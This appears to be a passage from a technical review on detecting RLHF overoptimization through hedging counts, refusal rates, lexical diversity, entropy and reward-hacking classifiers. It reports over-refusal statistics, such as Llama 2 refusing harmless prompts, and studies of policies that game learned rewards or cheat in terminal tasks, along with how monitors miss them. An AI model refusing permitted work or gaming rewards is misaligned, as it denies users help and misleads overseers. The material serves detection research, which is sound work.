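Simple statistics might have flagged the change in the programs. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow after training than before, and a short script can measure both. Wen and colleagues measured these only before and after training, so it is unknown when during training they changed. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was hardly better than guessing on their own policy.

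### Counting hedges

A count of phrases such as "probably" and "might" can't tell whether the doubt is justified.

| Sentence | Matches | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial was small, so the drug probably helps only a little." | 1 | Nothing, but the doubt is warranted |
| "Paris is probably the capital of France." | 1 | Scores the same as the sentence above |
| "You might enjoy the coastal route." | 1 | Counts a polite suggestion as doubt |
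| "Studies disagree about this." | 0 | Misses real uncertainty |

Errors of this sort cancel out in a comparison over time if they stay constant, but training may change them. If a policy switches from "probably" to "studies disagree", the hedge count falls even though its answers are no more confident. Reading a few dozen matches at the start of a run, and again when the alarm fires, is a quick way to check for this.

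### Which way hedging moves

Most of the evidence suggests that optimization lowers hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared a reward model's scores for plain statements, statements with "strengtheners" that express certainty, and statements with "weakeners" that express doubt. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Human labels in preference datasets were also biased against weakeners but showed no preference for strengtheners.

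These gaps are large. If every hedged answer scored 5.89 points below its plain counterpart, the share of hedged answers would fall from 50% to 5% at $\lambda = 0.5$ under the reweighting formula. Strengtheners also score below plain statements, so they should decline too, but less steeply. Consistent with this, models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse. The balance between the two may be a better statistic than either count alone.

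The same bias appears when models state their confidence as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested favored answers with high confidence scores, to varying degrees, and that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on every dataset. The released models in Yao and colleagues' study were also overconfident in their internal probabilities, typically giving their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their actual accuracy. These findings come from comparing finished models or scoring fixed texts, so they don't show when hedges disappear during a training run or whether they disappear before quality declines.

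The main counterexample comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, in which a reward model scored apologies highly, the policy came to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. This is a single illustrated case, with no figures for how often the apologies appeared or how early they began to spread. An apology isn't quite a hedge, but a phrase list meant to capture self-doubt could easily include both. If such a list finds 10 hedges and 2 apologies per hundred answers at the start of a run, and 4 hedges and 8 apologies later on, the total is 12 both times, so an alarm based on the total would miss two large changes that separate counts would catch.

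Before the run, a developer has to choose whether a rise or a fall in hedging counts as a warning, because afterward almost any change could be interpreted as one. Watching for both leads to either more false alarms or a later warning. If the change in hedging across healthy runs follows a normal distribution, an alarm set 1.64 standard deviations below the mean goes off in 5% of them. Adding an alarm the same distance above the mean doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. Moving both thresholds out to 1.96 standard deviations brings the rate back to 5%, but in the simplified model from the theory section, the divergence needed to reach a threshold grows with the square of that threshold, so the alarm would go off after about 42% more nats.

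Since the direction depends on the reward model, it makes sense to choose it by testing that model. A developer can take a few hundred answers from the starting policy, delete the hedges from some and add hedges to others, and see which versions score higher, then do the same with apologies. This test needs no human ratings, and it would probably have revealed the reward for apologies before training began if someone had thought to include them.

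### Hedging beside accuracy

A fall in hedging is good news if the policy now knows more. In this invented example, the overall rate falls from 36% to 28% in two different runs:

| | Accuracy | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge | All answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Run A | 80% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Run B | 60% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

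In run A, the policy hedges as sensibly as before but makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to hedge about. In run B, the policy is no more accurate than before, and its hedges no longer help the reader judge whether an answer is right. An alarm based on the overall hedging rate would respond the same way to both runs.

To tell them apart, a developer can keep a fixed set of questions with known short answers, check the model's answers by string matching, and count hedges separately in right and wrong answers. The most worrying pattern is a drop in hedging on wrong answers while accuracy stays flat. This would also make mistakes harder for people to spot, so a developer would want to catch it before relying on their ratings.

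## Experiments on refusal rate and lexical diversity

Like a count of hedges, a count of refusals doesn't distinguish right ones from wrong ones. Llama 2 was right to refuse to write a scam email. But it also refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying in the version Lambert quotes that it would not help anyone harm "Linux processes or any other living being". That refusal was wrong, because killing a process only means closing a program.

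### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

To measure mistakes of this kind, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. One type uses words with double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another places violence in a safe setting ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?"). A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so the researchers also wrote 200 harmful ones by making small edits to the harmless ones, for example changing killing a Python process to killing a person.

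| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, cut full refusals by 24 percentage points without any training. A developer therefore has to keep the system prompt fixed when comparing refusal rates across checkpoints.

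Röttger and colleagues labeled every answer by hand because refusals take many forms. String matching would have worked well for GPT-4, which used the same short apology in nearly all its full refusals, but less well for the other models. Some answers refused to help with "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time, and a phrase search would count these as full refusals. It could also miss an answer that suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, which is a full refusal but may contain no stock phrase.

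*RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biology research prompts, which it sorts into benign, borderline and dual-use tiers (dual-use research can also serve harmful ends). On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models, and three models refused more than half of the benign requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain as caution about risk. The rate also depends on how refusal is defined, since the overall figure was 30.2% for direct and indirect refusals but 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond were included.

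### Llama 2 and the amount of safety data

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, shows that false refusals increased with safety training. The researchers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding from none to all of their roughly 100,000 safety examples. They then ran a refusal classifier on two sets of answers.

On 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts, they rose from one (0.006%) to eight (0.05%), which implies about 16,000 prompts. The smaller set still gives stronger evidence, because its increase is about three standard errors, while a split at least as uneven as one against eight would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

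The average helpfulness score from a reward model stayed flat across the six versions. Refusals were too rare to change it much. If each of eight refusals in 16,000 answers had cut the score from 1 to 0, the average would have dropped by only 0.0005. A study that used this average as its reference score would have counted an alarm triggered by false refusals as a false alarm.

The classifier also didn't provide an early warning, because the researchers built it to measure overcaution they had already noticed by talking to the model. Their six versions of the model differ in the amount of safety data, not in training time, so the experiment can't show when refusals would have started to rise within a single run.

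### How the overall rate hides opposite movements

Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, partly because the two can conflict. The paper gives both scores for answers to a harmless request for spicy jokes to use at a comedy roast:

| Safety data used | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Jokes and a short caution | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Jokes and a short caution | 0.18 | 0.66 |
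| 25% | Refusal, then some mild material | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Refusal | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Refusal | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Among these answers, refusing goes with a higher safety score and a lower helpfulness score. By the covariance rule, optimizing the safety score would make refusals of this prompt more common, and optimizing the helpfulness score would make them rarer. Meta picked this single example to illustrate the effect of adding safety data, so it doesn't show how often the two rewards conflict this sharply.

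Overoptimization can therefore push the refusal rate up or down, and two errors can cancel out. In this invented example, a developer tests a policy on 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts:

| Policy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| After overoptimizing a harmlessness reward | 98 | 152 | 25% |
| After overoptimizing a helpfulness reward | 25 | 5 | 3% |
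| After learning to recognize harm better | 95 | 5 | 10% |
| After learning to react to alarming words | 50 | 50 | 10% |

The last two policies have the same overall refusal rate as the original, although one is much better and the other much worse. Counting refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts would reveal both changes with no extra work, provided the developer sorts the prompts beforehand. Both counts are needed because a model can improve on one kind of prompt while getting worse on the other. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests for its coding tool, but also refused more harmless ones.

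### Refusal rates in current models

On broader tests, false refusals are now rare. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model. For slightly older models, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 was the newest of the three and had the highest rate, which the commentary still describes as acceptable. An alarm triggered by a doubling of the rate would have gone off between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a developer has to decide in advance how large an increase in false refusals would count as a real decline in the model.

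Measuring rates this low also takes many prompts. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.23% takes nearly 7,000 prompts per checkpoint, by a standard sample-size calculation. A test with difficult prompts, like those in XSTest, needs far fewer, but only as long as the policy still gets some of them wrong.

Refusals in a finished product may not come from the policy. Claude Fable 5 had very low false-refusal rates in Anthropic's tests on usage policy, wellbeing and bias. Yet the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another firm found that the product passed about 8% of its tasks to an older model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block requests, and it expects those on the later Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses. A change in these classifiers would change the refusal rate even if the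 policy stayed the same, so an alarm for training should use answers taken directly from the policy.

No study described so far tracks both false refusals and a reference score through a training run, so none shows false refusals rising before a measured decline. The closest case is the policies that got high scores from a gold judge by refusing and citing an invented usage policy. Their refusals clearly accompanied overoptimization, but it is unknown which came first.

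### Distinct-2 on two samples

For refusals, the main choice is which prompts to test. For lexical diversity, it is which answers to pool. Suppose a developer asks two policies three times each to suggest a weekend activity, then calculates distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are unique:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Go for a walk in the park. | Go for a walk in the park. |
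| Second answer | Go for a walk in the woods. | Bake some bread with an old friend. |
| Third answer | Go for a walk in the park. | Visit a museum you have never seen. |
| All word pairs | 18 | 18 |
| Different word pairs | 7 | 18 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

All six answers have a distinct-2 of 1.00 when scored separately, so variety within an answer doesn't distinguish the policies. The score does detect a policy that repeats itself, but any reader would also notice repetition like that in Lambert's example of an overoptimized output, which is the word "Javascript" over and over. Twenty repetitions would score 1/19, or about 0.05.

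The ratio also depends on how much text the developer collects. If policy A repeats its three answers, the sample has 36 pairs but still only 7 different ones, so distinct-2 halves to 0.19 although the policy is the same. With a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely words, a random text of 100 words has an expected distinct-1 of about 0.95, and one of 1,000 words about 0.63. The usual length correction only approximately removes this difference for real text, where some words are far more common than others.

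Sampling temperature is another setting to hold fixed. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If a policy picks between two opening words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, two answers start with different words 32% of the time at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.6$, the probabilities become 91% and 9%, and two answers start with different words 16% of the time.

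### Diversity lost in preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety across answers to one prompt separately from variety across prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. If $D$ is any diversity score, $O_i$ the set of answers to prompt $i$, and $o_{i1}$ the first of them, the two measures are

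$$D_{\text{one prompt}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(O_i),\qquad D_{\text{across prompts}}=D\big(\{o_{11},o_{21},\dots,o_{N1}\}\big)$$

A policy that gives the same good answer every time it is asked a particular question scores low on the first measure but may score high on the second. A policy that writes in a single style whatever the question scores low on the second.

They compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained by imitation alone to summarize Reddit posts with the same model after RLHF. They measured $D$ with length-corrected distinct-n, distances between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and a classifier that looks for contradictions. On the first two measures, RLHF greatly reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and slightly reduced variety across prompts. The classifier showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16 with the same reward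 model left variety across prompts about as high as before or higher, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the less varied RLHF model also wrote better summaries, both of Reddit posts and of news articles it hadn't trained on. Kirk and colleagues had chosen the KL penalty to balance performance against overoptimization, so a warning based on falling diversity would have been a false alarm.

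A heavier KL penalty made performance worse, as expected, but it also reduced the diversity of answers to the same prompt. This is surprising because a policy held closer to its starting point should keep more of its original diversity, and Stiennon and colleagues had recommended the penalty partly to prevent collapse. Low diversity is therefore not a reliable sign that a policy has moved too far from its starting point.

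Kirk and colleagues also ran early tests on the instruction-following models that Dubois and colleagues had released, and saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that the measures, which were designed for short texts, don't work well on these models' answers, which RLHF had made much longer. The best human-scored curve of overoptimization therefore has no usable diversity measurement.

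### When words and meanings move apart

Later work suggests that counting words can miss a loss of variety entirely. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. The table shows how semantic diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, changed at each post-training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

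| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data, since Think's example answers came from only two teacher models. A threshold based on one recipe could easily be wrong for another that uses the same algorithm.

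Length-corrected distinct-n stayed level or rose while semantic diversity fell. On creative writing, Think's distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its semantic diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model was telling similar stories in more varied words. During Think's reinforcement learning stage, distinct-n fell on nearly all tasks while semantic diversity rose on most. A developer who tracked only distinct-n would have misjudged the change in semantic diversity both times.

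The loss of variety also did not mean that the stories got worse. A GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's in only about half of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes that the policy no longer makes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the drop remained, so most of it came from eliminating wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. This check takes little extra work, but it works only where a program can verify the answers.

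Training can also improve quality with less loss of diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar internal states and reports more varied wording and meaning than standard RLHF, with comparable quality. A developer who adopted this method would need a new diversity threshold, because diversity would normally decline less.

### Overused words and models that sound alike

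Diversity scores average over a whole vocabulary, so they barely change when a model overuses a single word. If a policy starts putting "tapestry" into one in ten of its 200-word answers, only one word in 2,000 changes, and distinct-1 changes by at most about 0.0005. A search for "tapestry" would find it in 10% of answers, but few people would think to search for "goblin", which one deployed model came to overuse.

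Comparing the frequency of every word with its frequency in the starting policy's answers avoids having to guess which words will change. But with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 1,000 by chance. Dividing the 5% by 20,000 keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 1,000 answers from each policy, this stricter test flags a word that goes from appearing in 1 answer to appearing in 30, but not one that goes from 1 to 20. A healthy training run will also change many word frequencies, so someone still has to read the list of flagged words and judge whether the changes matter.

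There is little evidence on timing. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes the uniform style known as "ChatGPTese" to preference learning, along with side effects such as models refusing to write poems that don't rhyme. These observations come from finished models, so they can't show whether a word becomes more frequent before quality falls.

Different companies' models also resemble one another. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found highly uniform outputs across many model families and sizes. Other models are therefore a poor baseline for spotting a policy's new verbal habit, because they may share it, and the policy's own earlier checkpoints are a better one.

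### Policy entropy and why it falls in healthy runs

Policy entropy measures the spread of next-token probabilities. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Training software can calculate it without generating extra text. Policy entropy isn't interchangeable with distinct-n. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

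Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and programming problems. The reward was an automatic check of the answer. Without measures to keep entropy up, accuracy on held-out problems closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $H$ is entropy, $R$ is accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With invented values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy would be 33% at 1 nat and 44% at 0.5 nats, and could never exceed 50%, its value when entropy reaches zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

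So an alarm on falling entropy would have gone off while the models were improving fastest. The formula describes a plateau with no later decline, so it can indicate that further training will achieve little but can't predict when quality will fall. Cui and colleagues chose problems with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, so their runs are evidence about healthy training.

The reweighting model from the theory section helps explain why entropy falls in such runs. Let $H_\lambda$ be the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole answers. Then

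$$\frac{dH_\lambda}{d\lambda}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log\pi_0,r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

The first term lowers entropy if answers that were already likely tend to score well. The second lowers it whenever answers to the same prompt still differ in reward. The formula doesn't include true quality, so if a policy gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and training raises the first to 95%, entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.20 nats whether that answer is right or wrong. If training instead favors the rarer answer, entropy rises until the two are equally likely and then falls. Cui and colleagues derived a similar rule for single tokens and found that the relevant covariance was mostly positive throughout training.

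Low entropy still has drawbacks. The same team kept entropy more than ten times as high as in an ordinary run by restraining updates on the tokens that reduced it most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, reports that this raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Answers also grew steadily longer in the improved runs, so a length alarm could have gone off falsely.

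*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a policy's answers to questions it has solved become less varied, the effect carries over to questions it hasn't solved. Counting different final answers to unsolved questions may therefore be more informative than average entropy, since repeating one wrong answer can't improve accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy collapse to worse calibration, a wider gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both papers connect reduced variety to a defect, but neither establishes that variety falls before the defect appears.

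*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy also declines continuously during RLHF, where the reward is learned. An entropy alarm therefore needs a threshold taken from earlier runs, as a KL divergence alarm does.

None of these studies shows lexical diversity or entropy falling before a measured decline from overoptimization. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) comes closest, linking excessive supervised fine-tuning to trouble in the reinforcement learning that follows. The overtrained checkpoint had an entropy of 0.024, against 0.184 for a moderately trained one. It solved slightly more math problems on the first try (15.8% against 15.2%), but fewer when it had several tries (27.0% against 30.5%). A developer could have measured the low entropy before reinforcement learning began, and it accompanied a weakness that first-try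 accuracy did not show. But the test with several tries showed the weakness at the same checkpoint, so entropy gave no earlier warning than that test.

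## Studies that test prediction directly

Most experiments so far recorded a statistic and a measure of quality but didn't use the statistic to predict quality. In a direct test, researchers use what a developer would know at some point in training to predict what happens next, then count misses and false alarms. A handful of studies, nearly all from 2026, come close to this, and one of them includes output length and lexical diversity among its predictors.

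### Forecasting the next checkpoint

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) analyzed training runs of small policies, about the size of GPT-2. Most runs used PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, and a few used DPO. The policies answered the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, provided the reference score by rating the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 10. Pairing each answer with the answer to the same prompt at the next checkpoint gave 1,920 transitions, or 30 per prompt.

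Abahana counts a transition as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while the Anthropic judge's score falls. This happened in 127 transitions, or 6.6%. The share was 14.5% under PPO without a KL penalty and zero in the DPO and supervised runs.

Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to predict these transitions from the earlier checkpoint alone, using a random 70% of the transitions for fitting and the rest for testing. The inputs were the learned reward, the two judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, length, lexical diversity and repetition. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.821, which means the model gives a randomly chosen hacking transition a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-hacking one 82% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 78.9% of the hacking transitions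 (its recall), and 16.7% of the transitions it flagged were hacking (its precision).

For a test set of about 576 transitions, these figures work out to roughly the following counts:

| | Hacking followed | No hacking followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| No alarm | 8 | 388 | 396 |
| Total | 38 | 538 | 576 |

There were five false alarms for every correct one. A random forest classifier ranked the transitions almost as well (AUC 0.813), but at its threshold it raised only about 17 alarms, 4 of them correct.

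Abahana recommends using such a model for triage, to choose which answers get more judge calls or human review. That seems reasonable, because a developer who read only the 180 flagged cases would have read 31% of the test set and found 79% of the hacking. Stopping a training run because of the same alarms would be much harder to justify.

### How much of this forecast is noise

Abahana split the transitions at random rather than by prompt, which made the test easier than it looks. With 30 transitions per prompt, about 21 would go into the training data and 9 into the test data. Neighboring transitions also share an answer, since the later answer in one is the earlier answer in the next. Abahana acknowledges that the result doesn't show whether the model would work on new prompts or new training runs.

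A more serious problem is that the strongest predictor was the earlier score from the Anthropic judge, and hacking is defined here as a fall in that score. The predictor's coefficient was 0.959, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of hacking by about 2.6. But a score that is high partly by luck will tend to be lower next time, whatever effect training has. The earlier learned reward had a coefficient of −0.432, which fits the same explanation, because a reward that is low by luck will tend to rise.

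This effect, regression to the mean, can be large. Suppose that training changes nothing, and that each answer's reward and judge score are fresh random draws at every checkpoint. If the earlier judge score is higher than a share $j$ of all judge scores, and the earlier reward is higher than a share $p$ of all rewards, the probability that the next transition counts as hacking is

$$j\,(1-p)$$

Ranking transitions by this product gives an AUC of 0.82, even though the data contain no overoptimization. Noise alone could therefore produce a result about as large as Abahana's. The close match between the two figures is a coincidence, since the real scores contained many ties and depended partly on the prompt.

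The counts also suggest a lot of noise. The reward rose while the judge's score fell in 127 transitions, and the reward fell while the judge's score rose in 122. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the counts were 37 and 30. If training were steadily raising the reward and lowering quality, the first count should be clearly larger than the second, but neither difference is bigger than chance would produce.

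Abahana's study may have contained little overoptimization to predict. When Abahana averaged over prompts, 4 of 31 checkpoint transitions counted as hacking, and none did once changes of 0.1 or less in either score were ignored. A better test would compare the full model with one that used only the earlier reward and judge scores. Any improvement would be evidence that length and diversity help with prediction.

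### What length and diversity added

The coefficients for length and distinct-1 were 0.484 and 0.447. With the other inputs held constant, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of hacking by about 62% for length and 56% for distinct-1. The coefficient for distinct-1 would have to be negative to support an alarm on falling diversity. The coefficients for distinct-2 and repetition were negative, at −0.285 and −0.339.

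These signs are hard to interpret separately because the inputs are closely related. For example, longer answers usually have a lower distinct-1, so the model may be using one to correct for the other. Abahana warns against interpreting them causally.

A simpler comparison offers little evidence that answer length works as a warning. Answers averaged 59.3 words after a hacking transition and 52.4 after other transitions, but they had become shorter in both groups, by 3.9 and 2.7 words respectively. An alarm triggered by growing length would therefore have missed the hacking transitions. The difference in average length may only mean that some prompts call for longer answers.

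### Base rates and false alarms

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when the event is rare. The calculation is easiest in odds:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

In Abahana's test set, the odds before an alarm were 38 to 538. Recall was 79% (30 of 38) and the false alarm rate was 28% (150 of 538), so an alarm multiplied the odds by 2.8, giving the 30 to 150 shown in the table above.

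*EvalStop* (2026) reports similar figures for whole training runs, in a system that schedules many RLHF jobs on shared hardware. An alarm that fired when the training loss stopped improving caught 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and fired on 24.7% of the healthy ones. It distinguished them poorly because loss leveled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut off 64.5% of the healthy runs. An alarm based on evaluating the model during training did far better, firing on only 1.5% of healthy runs, but it requires measuring quality directly, which takes more computation.

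A small text classifier has some of the best published results among inexpensive detectors. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network to turn the log of an agent working in a computer terminal into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. A logistic regression on the embedding then estimated whether the agent had cheated. It had an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83% of the cheating at a 5% false alarm rate. The researchers estimate that the classifier costs about one ten-thousandth as much per log as a large language model acting as judge, which did about equally well.

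The classifier reads a finished log, so it detects cheating only after it has happened. It also depends on what the agent writes about its own reasoning. Removing that text cut the AUC to 0.621, and training a new network without it raised it only to 0.763. The cheating agents had been instructed to look for exploits, although the researchers used logs edited to hide that instruction. An agent that learns an exploit during training may explain itself less openly.

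The table below uses the odds formula to show what share of each detector's alarms would be correct if 1%, 5% or 50% of cases were bad.

| Detector | Alarm multiplies the odds by | 1% bad | 5% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau, *EvalStop* | 1.6 | 2% | 8% | 61% |
| Logistic regression, Abahana | 2.8 | 3% | 13% | 74% |
| Random forest, Abahana | 4.4 | 4% | 19% | 81% |
| Embedding classifier, Belenky and colleagues | 17 | 14% | 47% | 94% |

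The cases are runs in the first row, pairs of answers in the next two and logs in the last, so comparing the rows isn't a fair way to rank the methods. But the columns show why a detector tested on a balanced set of good and bad cases can be less reliable in practice. If only one case in twenty is bad, more than half of the alarms would be false, even with the embedding classifier.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate at each checkpoint would go off about five times in a healthy run with 100 checkpoints. A developer therefore needs to know the false alarm rate for a whole run, and estimating it takes many healthy runs.

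### Runs with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which shortcut a policy will find or when it will start using it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the shortcut themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language model grades each answer against a rubric, and the answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if a second model detects a chosen feature in it. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers keep the rubric grade as the reference score.

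They trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). On each task they planted four biases, one per run:

- lexical, which rewards particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"
- tone, which rewards warm closing remarks
- self-praise, which rewards answers that commend themselves
- format, which rewards a fixed three-part structure

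Six of the eight runs hacked the reward. The policy did not adopt the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench.

The researchers date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus is above a threshold and the feature appears in a large enough share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice hardly mattered for most runs, but for the format bias on VerInstruct the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. In that run, a lead time of less than about 140 steps could disappear with different thresholds.

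They then checked whether anything in the first 60 steps, before any run had started to hack, was related to the timing of the hacking. They used an odds ratio to compare how often the planted feature appeared in answers that did the task well and in answers that didn't. For example, if 20% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

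| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Log-reading agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

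Hacking began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers early on. The rank correlation between the odds ratio for this association and the onset of hacking is −0.83. With only six runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison includes only runs that hacked, so it can't show whether the odds ratio predicts which runs will hack.

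The covariance rule from the theory section predicts this pattern. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be the first judge's grade, and let $p$ be the share of answers with the feature. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,\;c+0.5s) = \mathrm{Cov}(s,c) + 0.5\,p(1-p)$$

The first term gives an extra push to a feature that goes with good answers. The second term is tiny when the feature is rare. It is about 90 times smaller when the feature appears in one answer in 1,000 than when it appears in one in ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is also why two of the biases never took hold.

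This is one of the few real forecasts in the literature, because the researchers measured the odds ratio before the event. The method would be harder to use in ordinary training, where a developer doesn't have the unbiased grade and has to guess the feature. The nearest substitute is each candidate statistic's covariance with the proxy reward, which predicts that the statistic will grow but not that quality will fall.

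Exploiting a planted bias in CHERRL did not always reduce quality below that of the original policy. On the HealthBench benchmark, the original policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. The policies that exploited the lexical and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the original, while the self-praise policy scored 36.1. An alarm in the lexical or tone run would have correctly detected the shortcut, but a developer who judged quality against the original policy would have counted it as a false alarm. On VerInstruct, all three policies that hacked scored below the original on an instruction-following benchmark.

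### Finding an onset afterward

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset from the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate grades or the planted bias. It can choose which steps to read, run calculations and revise its estimates. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and each run cost about five cents.

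The researchers compared the agent with two fixed monitors, which sampled three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, even though one of them was given the scores. Their estimates also varied widely when the researchers repeated the test. The standard deviation was about 160 steps for the monitor without scores, compared with about 8 for the agent. That monitor flagged the VerInstruct self-praise run 146 steps before the onset, but this shouldn't count as an early warning because its estimates varied so much.

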